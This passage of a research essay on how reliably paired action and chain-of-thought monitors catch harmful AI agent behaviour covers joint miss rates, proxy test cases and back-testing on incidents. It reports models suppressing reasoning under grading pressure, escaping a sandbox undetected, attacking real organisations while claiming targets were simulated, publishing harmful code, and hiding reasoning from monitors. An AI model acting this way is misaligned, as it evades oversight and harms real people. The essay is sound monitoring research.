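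These results suggest that training pressure does not always make reasoning monitors worse. In the invented population at the start of this section, cutting the reasoning monitor's miss rate on unclear behaviour from 30% to 10% would reduce the highest joint miss rate from 9% to 3%. In the coding test, however, the monitor still missed 63% of the remaining cheating, and the researchers say more work is needed to show whether the gains hold up against attempts to evade monitoring.

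### Whether to rely on the worst case

The first argument for using only worst-case figures is that joint misses leave no flags. In the invented population, if the joint miss rate rose from 1.8% to 9%, the number of flags per 1,000 harmful actions would fall from 982 to 910, which a developer could easily mistake for a small improvement in behaviour. Averages can also hide the problem before the rate rises. Shiromani and Richter (2026) found in *A False Average* that a reasoning monitor's average catch rate can conceal failure on the cases that only the reasoning reveals.

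OpenAI faced a question of this kind when it discovered that graders had accidentally seen the chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company reports no clear loss of monitorability but says it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Its evidence included a steady score on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, the same tests it later used for Astra.

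Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how serious damage could occur while a score stays steady. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked down only those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs, so it would have marked down about 1.5 runs in 100,000 for this reason. The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire, and its average score on ordinary tests would hardly change.

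The reviewer nevertheless put the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%, and said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern raised by the discovery. Even if suppression had happened, the reviewer expected the model's reasoning to reveal most attempts at damaging actions. But the reviewer also said that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively. Whether the same facts support a claim can therefore depend on the standard of proof.

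One argument that worst-case figures overstate the risk is that a model able to avoid monitors won't necessarily do so. In 2026 OpenAI found that the reasoning models of the time struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought. Newer models do better in AISI's tests, but those tests instruct them to leave something out of their reasoning, and they struggle to keep leaving it out over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. In 64% of runs of another AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try to leave a weakly protected sandbox. When it did try, 45% of its attempts succeeded without alerting an action monitor, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. All of these runs put the model in a situation designed to test for escape.

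A worst-case standard is also hard to apply in practice. Some conceivable behaviour probably leaves no evidence for either monitor, so counting every conceivable behaviour would make the highest joint miss rate 100% and every coverage claim worthless. The developer therefore has to list the behaviours it considers available to the system, and careful people may disagree about that list. If the list is too short, the estimated worst-case miss rate can be too low.

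Much of the disagreement is about how likely adaptation is and how much damage an adapted system would do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system has adapted. The expected joint miss rate is 0.95 × 1.8% + 0.05 × 9%, or about 2.2%, which is close to the average the developer measured. But if harmful actions by an adapted system do 20 times as much damage as those by an unadapted one, the case where the system has adapted accounts for about 84% of the expected damage from missed actions.

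The average joint miss rate is therefore a reasonable basis for a claim about ordinary mistakes if the model shows no sign of adapting and was not trained using the monitors. For a claim about deliberate sabotage, or about a model that training has rewarded for avoiding flags, the developer should use the highest joint miss rate it has found and name the behaviours it tested. A developer can also make an argument that depends less on reasoning monitors. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on these monitors, so accidental training pressure on the reasoning weakened its argument less than it would have weakened a claim of 99% coverage.

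## What a sample of tests can show about joint misses

A developer may base its claim on the average joint miss rate or on the highest rate among the behaviours it has listed. Either way, it has to find the rate by running both monitors on the same harmful cases, recording both verdicts on each one, and counting the cases that both monitors missed.

### Both verdicts on every case

Suppose a developer gives 300 harmful cases to both monitors and gets these invented results:

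| | Reasoning monitor flags | Reasoning monitor misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Action monitor flags | 249 | 21 | 270 |
| Action monitor misses | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 270 | 30 | 300 |

Each monitor misses 30 of the 300 cases (10%), and both miss 9 of them, so the joint miss rate is 3%. The reasoning monitor catches 21 of the action monitor's 30 misses, an added detection rate of 70%. Publishing the number of cases caught by both monitors, by only the action monitor, by only the reasoning monitor, and by neither would let readers calculate all these rates.

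If the misses were independent, about 3 cases would get past both monitors, and 9 or more would do so only about one time in a thousand. A test of 300 cases is therefore enough to reject independence here, but it gives only a rough estimate of the joint miss rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 5.6%.

The developer has to fix both thresholds before the test. Otherwise, it could pick thresholds that happen to catch the nine joint misses. It also needs the same table for harmless cases, to count the false alarms under the either rule. If it wants to report the highest joint miss rate for any kind of harmful behaviour, it needs a separate table for each kind.

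If the reasoning monitor takes a lot of computation, the developer can run it on only the 30 cases that the action monitor missed, which is enough to find the joint miss rate. The developer still needs 300 harmful test cases to identify those 30.

### No joint misses in 300 cases

A developer with good monitors may find no joint misses at all. This doesn't mean that the joint miss rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If the rate is q and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases include no joint miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

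(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

If an event has not occurred in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. For monitors, if 300 independent cases produce no joint miss, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no joint miss.

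Each joint miss that does turn up raises the limit:

| Joint misses found | Upper limit from 300 cases | Cases needed for a limit of 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

A good pair of monitors is most likely to fail the smallest test. A pair with a true joint miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a joint miss, but a 46% chance of having at most three in 773 cases. The developer has to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good enough would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

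Worst-case claims require far more cases. To show that the joint miss rate is below 1% for each of ten kinds of harmful behaviour, the developer needs about 300 cases of each kind, or 3,000 in total. Even if the true rate were 0.1% for every kind, the developer would have only about a 5% chance of finding no joint misses in all 3,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs. The method divides the chance of that result under a higher rate by its chance under a lower one. With 300 cases, and rates of 1% and 0.5%, this is

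(0.99 / 0.995)³⁰⁰ = 0.22

so the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 4.5. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05% the ratio is 0.86, and the odds hardly change. Three hundred clean cases are useful evidence against a joint miss rate of 1%, but almost no help in deciding whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000.

The upper limit is not an estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in further calculations to be conservative may backfire. A developer that put 1% into the formula for harm stopped would probably understate what its monitors achieve, and might spend money on detection when it needed that money for faster responses. A Bayesian calculation gives an expected rate instead, but the result depends on the starting assumption. If all rates are assumed equally likely, the expected rate after 300 clean cases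 is 1/302, or 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral assumption, gives 0.17%. The paper therefore recommends starting from what is already known, which for two monitors would include the evidence that misses tend to overlap.

### Repeated runs of the same task

The rule of three assumes independent cases, and tests of AI agents often break this assumption. Building a realistic task takes more work than rerunning one, so a developer may build 30 tasks and run each of them ten times. If both monitors catch the first run of a task, they will probably catch the other nine as well.

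Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 300 runs then carry about as much information as 300 / 5.5, or 55, independent cases. If the test finds no joint misses, the upper limit on the joint miss rate rises from 1% to about 5%.

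The table shows the same 300 runs divided among different numbers of tasks. The last column counts each task as one case, which is correct if all runs of a task give the same result.

| Tasks × runs per task | Effective sample at ρ = 0.5 | Upper limit | Upper limit if each task counts once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 × 3 | 150 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 30 × 10 | 55 | 5.3% | 9.5% |
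| 10 × 30 | 19 | 14.3% | 25.9% |

Running the same tasks more often barely helps. With 30 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, going from ten runs per task to a hundred raises the effective sample size only from 55 to 59, and more runs can never raise it above 60. The developer would learn more from five new tasks than from 2,700 extra runs of the old ones.

Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in this way is only a rough approximation, and prefers a model in which each task has its own rate. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives an upper limit of 3.4% for 30 tasks with ten runs each and the same correlation. This limit is more favorable to the developer than 5.3%, but it is still more than three times the 1% that the rule of three gives for 300 independent cases.

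All of these figures depend on ρ, and a test without joint misses can't show how strongly joint misses cluster within tasks. The developer could estimate ρ from one monitor's misses, which are more common, but joint misses may cluster more strongly. Counting each task only once removes the need to estimate ρ.

The usual error bars have a similar problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, but the formula gives an error of zero when every run has the same result. The method also needs many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark study, cites about 50 as the usual minimum, because standard errors tend to be too small with fewer. In simulations with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage across sample sizes.

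Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to make these corrections. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the correlation. One of them, the model card for Claude 2, reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. To let outsiders correct a joint miss rate, a developer would have to publish the number of tasks, the number of runs of each, and how the joint misses were spread among the tasks.

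### Estimating what both monitors missed

In deployment nobody knows how many harmful cases there were, so the developer can't fill in the cell for joint misses. It might still be able to estimate the total number of harmful cases from the overlap between the two monitors' flags. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If 60% of the marked animals turn up in the second group, they assume the second group contains 60% of the whole population.

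Suppose that reviewers confirm 80 harmful cases flagged by the action monitor and 60 flagged by the reasoning monitor, with 48 cases on both lists. The reasoning monitor flagged 48 of the action monitor's 80 cases, or 60%. If it flagged 60% of all harmful cases, the total is

80 × 60 / 48 = 100

The monitors flagged 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different cases, so an estimated 8 got past both. Allowing only for chance, a standard 95% interval for the total number of cases is about 92 to 108.

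*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes how software engineers adopted the method. Several inspectors look for defects in the same document, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many defects remain.

For two monitors, the method assumes that their misses are independent, just as multiplying their miss rates does. In the example, the action monitor misses 20% of the estimated 100 cases and the reasoning monitor misses 40%, so multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 8%. The developer therefore can't use the estimate to check whether the misses are independent.

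Capture-recapture can badly underestimate joint misses, as the 1,000 harmful cases in the easy-and-hard population show. Each monitor flags 900 cases, and both flag about 868 of the same ones. Together they flag about 932 different cases and miss about 68. Capture-recapture estimates the total as 900 × 900 / 868, or about 933, which implies that both monitors missed only about 1 case. The usual 95% interval would stop at three or four missed cases, so the developer would get no warning from it.

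The estimate fails because only about 33 of the 100 hard cases are on either list, and the 900 easy cases make the two monitors look as if they agree on nearly everything. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of hospital records, notes the general rule that positive dependence between two sources leads to an underestimate and negative dependence to an overestimate.

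A cascade makes the estimate useless. If a text monitor reads only what an activation probe passes on, every case it flags is also on the probe's list, so the method always estimates that nothing was missed. For example, if the probe's list has 80 cases and the text monitor's has 60, the overlap is 60 and the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 60 = 80, which is the number already on the probe's list.

Mistakes in the lists also distort the estimate. Suppose the action monitor's list also contained 20 false alarms. The estimated total would be 100 × 60 / 48, or 125, and the estimate of unseen cases would rise from 8 to 13. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the same error in ecology, where mistakes in reading animals' DNA create "ghost" individuals that researchers never catch again. Human review removes the false alarms, but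 if one team confirms both monitors' flags, any harmful case it doesn't recognise disappears from both lists.

### A test with a known total

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on a related problem. AI agents' recorded actions ran through a test system that kept a complete count hidden from the estimator. Outages made two activity logs lose records at the same time. The 95% interval estimated from those two logs alone contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs. The estimates were too low by 54 actions on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

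The results improved greatly when Theodoro added a record of the system's final state, which lost actions for a different reason: later actions had overwritten or undone them. The interval then contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs that failed integrity checks. If these count as failures, the result is 269 out of 300, or 90%.)

This was possible because the outages were about equally likely to remove an action whether or not the final state showed it. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that were invisible in the final state. The share of intervals that contained the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, though the intervals were barely wider. The equivalent for two monitors would be that cases that are hard for one are also somewhat harder for the other. Nothing in the estimate itself revealed the problem,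 so Theodoro recommends examining how the logs work before trusting the result.

### Adding a third monitor

*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that researchers can't test for dependence with only two lists. With a third list, they can estimate the dependence between each pair. But *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* notes that they still have to assume there is no further dependence among all three.

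This assumption can matter a lot. If the developer adds a third monitor of the same kind in the easy-and-hard population, about 55 of the 1,000 cases get past all three. An estimate from the expected counts that allows for dependence between each pair of monitors, but no additional dependence among all three, gives about 207 unseen cases.

Another option is Chao's lower bound, which *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* used because milder cases of whooping cough are less likely to be tested and reported. The method squares the number of cases found by exactly one source and divides by twice the number found by exactly two. In the easy-and-hard population, this is 37² / (2 × 60), or about 11 unseen cases. The developer would have estimates of 11 and 207 from the same flags, neither close to the actual 55.

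Using more monitors might make the estimates more accurate. Briand and colleagues tested several of these methods on requirements documents from NASA experiments, where the defects were already known. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low. With four or more, they recommended a method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. However, four language-model monitors may have more blind spots in common than four people with different experience.

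### Dependent tests in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades because many diseases have no perfect test. In 1985, Vacek showed that a covariance formula gives the chance that two tests both miss an infected person. The same formula applies to two monitors' joint misses.

*Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) applies this formula to two tests for a parasitic worm, given to 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada. The stool examination was positive for 40 people and the blood test for 125. Both were positive for 38 people and both negative for 35. These results fit two explanations equally well. Either the infection rate was 25% and the blood test raised many false alarms, or the rate was 77% and the stool examination missed most infections. Dendukuri and Joseph used experts' prior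 estimates of each test's accuracy to choose between such explanations. They warn that the answer depends strongly on those estimates, even with a very large number of patients.

Walter and Irwig (1988) explain in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* that two tests have more unknowns than results, even if their errors are independent. The five unknowns are the share of people with the disease and two error rates for each test, but the table of results provides only three independent numbers. Three tests have seven unknowns and provide seven independent numbers, so researchers can calculate all the unknowns, but only if they assume the errors are independent.

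Walter and Irwig give the example of three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Assuming independent errors, they estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of these cases. Multiplying those miss rates implies that only about 2 of the 1,513 men whom all three judged clear had the condition. But Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with two of the radiologists making correlated errors. The number of cases missed by all three could then be higher, and the table has no spare information for checking this.

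Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much this matters. *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic-test performance* (Torrance-Rynard and Walter, 1997) found that wrongly assuming independence often caused relatively little bias, but that the bias could be more serious when a disease is rare and the tests raise many false alarms, as in population screening. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) also found generally small bias when a hidden factor moderately affected both tests. The covariance was largest when the factor split patients into two groups and strongly affected both tests, as in the easy-and-hard population.

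A small bias in the estimate of each test's accuracy can produce a large error in the estimated joint miss rate. In the easy-and-hard population, a developer relying on confirmed flags would estimate that each monitor catches 96.4% of harmful cases, when the true figure is 90%. The same developer would estimate that 1 case got past both monitors, when the true number is 68. Monitoring also resembles population screening because harmful cases are rare.

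Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers aren't sure it exists, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. This is sensible advice for monitors too, but the developer still has to choose which form of dependence to assume. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that different forms lead to substantially different estimates, and that with ten or fewer tests it is usually very hard to tell which form is right.

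### Checking what neither monitor flagged

The schistosomiasis study discusses another remedy, which is to give some of the patients a definitive test. A developer can similarly have people thoroughly investigate a random sample of tasks, including ones that neither monitor flagged. The developer can then count the problems in the sample that both monitors missed, instead of relying on an assumption about how dependent their misses are.

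*TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, used this approach to estimate how many relevant bug reports its filters had discarded. Two people examined 600 of the discarded reports, chosen at random, without seeing the language model's decisions. They found 4 relevant reports, which implied about 45 in the whole discarded set, with a 95% interval of 14 to 111. The filters had therefore kept between 70% and 95% of the relevant reports.

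For AI agents, harmful cases may be too rare for random sampling to work well. Suppose 50 of 100,000 tasks are harmful, and investigators examine 3,000 unflagged tasks and find no harm. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged tasks could be harmful, which is about 100 tasks. That is twice the actual number of harmful tasks, so the sample doesn't rule out a joint miss rate of 100%. The developer could examine more of the tasks where it expects harm, such as those with access to passwords or customer data, and adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling. It would still need a random sample of the rest, because it may be wrong about where the harm is.

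### Where the known cases come from

The reliability of a joint-miss count also depends on which harmful cases are tested. OpenAI checked its monitor against transcripts that employees had flagged, which could have revealed whether the monitor had stopped working. But the flags were independent only in that employees didn't rely on the monitor to make them. As GovAI objects, the cases employees noticed may have been easier for the monitor to catch than the ones they overlooked.

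Suppose employees notice half of the easy cases in the easy-and-hard population and none of the hard ones. They then flag 450 of the 1,000 harmful cases, and there is an 84% chance that the two monitors together catch all 450. If they do, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.7% for the joint miss rate, about a tenth of the true 6.8%. More reports of easy cases would lower the limit further without changing the true rate. Cases that people discover through their consequences, such as missing data or an unexplained login, are better for estimating the joint miss rate because nobody had to find the transcript suspicious first.

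The test set can also be circular. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) tests how many known security flaws language models find in code, and also tests Snyk's own scanner. The scanner scores 100% for every type of flaw because its findings define the set of known flaws. Similarly, a developer that built its test set from harmful cases its own monitors had flagged would find a joint miss rate at or near zero.

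Labels from another language model can cause a milder form of this problem. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that one observer, such as a senior doctor, is always right, because this distorts the estimated error rates of all the others. Suppose a labelling model correctly labels all 900 easy cases as harmful but only 20 of the 100 hard ones. The two monitors would jointly miss about 14 of these 920, and the developer would report a joint miss rate of 1.5% instead of 6.8%. The developer could detect the error by having people who haven't seen any model's verdict label a random sample of the cases the labelling model called harmless.

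## Whether test results hold in deployment and for the next model

If a developer runs both monitors on 3,000 correctly labelled harmful cases and finds no joint misses, the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate is 0.1%. The developer could still know little about its deployed agents, because that limit covers only harm like that in the tests, and a deployed agent may do harm of another kind. The result may also stop applying when the developer replaces the model that runs the agent.

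Most harmful cases in such tests are proxy cases, because developers have few real ones. Before deployment they have none, as AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) points out. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) write that a developer would like to estimate the chance that a monitor fails to flag the transcript containing a deployed agent's first dangerous action. For two monitors under the either rule, this is the chance that both fail to flag it.

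### How proxy cases differ from real misbehaviour

To make a proxy case, a tester often gives an agent an ordinary task, such as reorganising a company's server settings, and secretly tells it to do something harmful as well. The tester then deletes the secret instruction from the transcript and gives the rest to the monitor.

A deployed agent won't have that instruction, so its harmful behaviour will have a different cause and may look different. Traces of the instruction can also survive in the test transcript. Griffin and colleagues found that agents commonly write about a "side task" because the tester's instructions used those words, sometimes even in code comments and variable names. This gives the monitor an easy clue, because nobody appears to have requested a side task. But Griffin and colleagues also saw monitors treat this kind of oddity as an honest mistake by an agent that must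 have imagined an instruction.

Testers also use closed environments where the agent can't do real damage, and these may not resemble the company's own systems. They have to specify the harm in advance so that they can tell whether the agent did it. In the Slack case, the agent was working on an ordinary debugging request when it took a token it had no permission to use. Someone listing harms such as deleting data or disabling a monitor might not have thought to include that.

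Leftover traces can distort a combined claim in more than one way. In the invented example below, 80% of the proxy cases contain a giveaway phrase, and any monitor that sees the phrase catches the case. When a monitor doesn't see the phrase, it misses 40% of cases, independently of the other monitor.

| | Test with the phrase in the reasoning only | Test with the phrase in the reasoning and the code | Deployment, without the phrase |
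|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Action monitor misses | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| Reasoning monitor misses | 8% | 8% | 40% |
| Both miss | 3.2% | 3.2% | 16% |
| Added detection | 92% | 60% | 60% |

In both tests, the measured joint miss rate is a fifth of its true value. If the phrase appears only in the reasoning, the test also overstates how much detection the reasoning monitor adds. If the phrase appears in the code too, the test measures the added detection correctly, because the action monitor catches every case with the phrase, so all the cases it misses are ordinary ones.

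### Why a proxy result needs an argument

Griffin and colleagues found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how they prepared the test cases. To claim that the real miss rate is close to 0.2%, a developer with results like these has to argue that the cases behind that figure resemble real misbehaviour more closely than the others do.

A narrow range of results also needs justification, since it may be narrow only because the testers tried few kinds of cases. Griffin and colleagues add that the real miss rate could lie outside the range even if no other feasible test would have changed the estimate.

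They call the missing step a legitimacy argument, meaning an explicit explanation of why results on proxy cases support a particular conclusion about deployment. Developers rarely spell one out. The study itself also needs one, because its agent was less capable than its monitor. In most deployments of leading models, the agent is at least as capable as the monitor, so the range could differ there.

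A legitimacy argument has a lot to establish. Let e be the share of real harmful cases that resemble nothing in the test. If the developer knows nothing about how the monitors perform on those cases, it can say only that

joint miss rate ≤ (1 − e) × measured joint miss rate + e

If the measured rate is 1% and e is 10%, the limit is 10.9%. A developer that measured no joint misses in an unlimited number of tests would still need e to be 1% or less to claim 99% coverage. More tests of the same kind narrow the confidence interval around the measured rate but do not reduce e. New kinds of tests can reduce e if they resemble harm that the earlier tests left out.

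A high miss rate is easier to interpret than a low one. If both monitors miss many cases of a plausible kind of harm, the developer has found a weakness worth fixing, even if it doesn't know how common that harm will be. A low miss rate supports a claim about deployment only if the developer can also argue that the test cases were informative.

### Whether harsher tests are enough

Developers commonly argue that their tests are conservative, meaning harsher than they expect deployment to be. For example, they may let testers know more about the monitors than a deployed agent would. If the monitors still catch nearly everything, the developers conclude that the monitors will do at least as well in deployment. The extra harshness is supposed to make up for differences between testing and deployment that nobody thought of.

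Griffin and colleagues object that the harsher a test is, the more likely it is to produce a high miss rate, and the easier that rate is to dismiss as unrealistic. If a developer would have explained away a miss rate of 20%, it shouldn't get much credit for a miss rate of 1%. The developer can partly answer this objection by stating in advance which result would make it withdraw its claim, much as Zanolini committed to reporting a failed worst-case test of payment monitors as a negative result. But it still has to choose how harsh to make the test, because a test that any conceivable monitor would fail gives no information about this one.

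If the developer makes the tests milder to avoid that problem, it becomes hard to show that the tests are still harsher than reality. Griffin and colleagues' examples support this second objection, because leftovers from the tester's instructions could push the miss rate up or down, and some of these effects surprised the researchers. I think this objection is the more serious one for a pair of monitors, since a test can be hard for one and easy for the other. Proxy cases might disguise their harmful commands well while the agent's chain of thought describes the plan openly. By contrast, when Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, the tool results gave plenty of evidence and the reasoning misled the monitor.

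Testing each monitor on the cases that are hardest for it doesn't solve this. In the earlier invented population of three kinds of harmful behaviour, the action monitor misses 50% of the behaviour that is clear from the reasoning, and the reasoning monitor misses 50% of the behaviour that is clear from the actions. Both monitors miss only 1% of the cases in these two kinds, but they both miss 9% of the third kind, which is unclear from both the actions and the reasoning, even though each monitor alone misses just 30% of it. A test on only the first two kinds would therefore understate how often both monitors miss the same behaviour, though a developer might consider it very conservative because it overstates how often each monitor misses on its own.

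A harsh test can still support a narrower claim. If the action monitor caught commands that the testers had deliberately made hard to recognise, that is evidence about well-disguised commands, but not about a persuasive chain of thought that the testers never tried.

### Testing monitors on real incidents

Developers can also back-test their monitors by running them on records of past incidents. The harm in these records occurred without anyone inventing it or instructing the agent to cause it, so the records can contain features that testers didn't anticipate. In Anthropic's replay of the PyPI incident, for example, the monitor did much better without the chain of thought. Griffin and colleagues know of no published method for preparing proxy cases that had produced the same kind of reasoning about a simulation, and no evaluation of a monitor had caught the failure.

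A separate incident suggests this kind of reasoning isn't a one-off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

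Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in models from other companies, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5. They warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A developer could use recreations like these to add cases with misleading reasoning to its test set, and then count how often the action monitor catches attacks that the reasoning monitor lets through.

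A developer could also check how often each monitor flags the 34 other runs, which would give a false-alarm rate on the same task.

Back-testing can't support a claim of 99% coverage because there are too few incidents. Even if at least one monitor caught the harmful behaviour in all 9 runs, and the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the joint miss rate would be 28%. But one model produced all 9 runs in one evaluation, and counting them as a single case would raise the limit to 95%. Running the recreated test hundreds of times would give more transcripts, but they would again be proxy cases, all about one kind of harm.

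The incidents also come from models and settings that a company may no longer use. Griffin and colleagues point out that an earlier model may behave differently from its successor. A developer could instead collect incidents from the new model in a more secure setting, but that setting would differ from the intended deployment. For the most dangerous behaviour, waiting for a representative real case would defeat the purpose of monitoring.

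If the developer uses an incident to improve its monitors, replaying that incident no longer gives independent evidence about their miss rate. Suppose the developer changes the reasoning monitor's prompt so that the monitor no longer accepts claims that a system is simulated, then replays the PyPI incident, and the monitor catches it. This shows that the change worked on that transcript, but the developer chose the change to fix that case. Holding some incidents back for testing would help, but few are available, and the developer couldn't use the ones it held back to improve the monitors.

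OpenAI tests its monitors on both recorded incidents and simulated attacks. This is sensible because the attacks provide more cases, and the incidents can reveal features that the attacks lack. If the monitors do much worse on the incidents, even a handful of incidents can be enough to reject the argument that the attacks were informative.

### Long transcripts

Test transcripts can also be much shorter than real ones. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A harmful command may take up a few dozen of them, and a language-model monitor has to find it among the rest. The main finding of *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) is that monitors perform worse as context length increases. Griffin and colleagues cite this study and recommend varying transcript length in future tests.

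Length is likely to affect both monitors at once, which makes it a source of joint misses. Assume that each monitor misses 5% of harmful cases in short transcripts and 30% in long ones, and that their misses are independent within each length:

| | Harmful cases in long transcripts | Each monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tests | 10% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Deployment | 60% | 20% | 5.5% |

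Each monitor's miss rate is 2.7 times as high in deployment as in the tests, but the joint miss rate is nearly 5 times as high. The developer could avoid underestimating the joint miss rate by reporting it for each range of lengths and weighting the results by how often each range occurs in deployment.

It could also split a long transcript into passages and have the monitors read each one separately. The passages would be closer in length to the test transcripts, but this adds false alarms. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless passages, and its errors on different passages are independent, it will flag at least one passage in about 40% of harmless 50-passage transcripts. The monitor may also miss harm that it could recognise only by comparing passages, such as an agent copying a password early on and using it several hours later.

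Griffin and colleagues suggest varying two other features of long-running agents. Some agents keep files or notes between sessions, so one transcript may contain only part of what they did. Some summarize their earlier history when it gets too long. If the monitors receive only the summary, both the action monitor and the reasoning monitor depend on the agent having mentioned the relevant action in it.

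### What newer models can do without writing

The comparison between test and deployment changes again when a company introduces a new model. Taylor and colleagues at AISI used the institute's pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that make models monitorable. One such property is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra raised the maximum from about 6 minutes to about 40. 凤凰网科技 notes that these times estimate the problems' difficulty for a strong student, not how long the model worked on them.

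Mathematics problems are a proxy for the planning that harmful behaviour might require. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning may not be able to plan 40 minutes of sabotage that way, because sabotage may involve reading files, reacting to errors and remembering earlier steps. But the result weakens the argument that a model has to write down a difficult plan. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is difficult to hide or requires long reasoning.

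In the earlier invented example, the reasoning monitor's added detection was 66% when 60% of the action monitor's misses needed written planning, and 42% when only 20% did. If a new model could do two thirds of that planning without writing it down, the added detection would fall from 66% to 42%. With an action monitor that misses 10%, the joint miss rate would rise from 3.4% to 5.8%, even though the reasoning monitor and its success rates on the two kinds of case hadn't changed.

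### Control over the chain of thought

A model can also leave information out of the reasoning it does write. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured controllability, or how well models follow instructions about their reasoning. Its test, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words.

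*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, reports how well 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". The models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions like the "chromosome" one 5% of the time.

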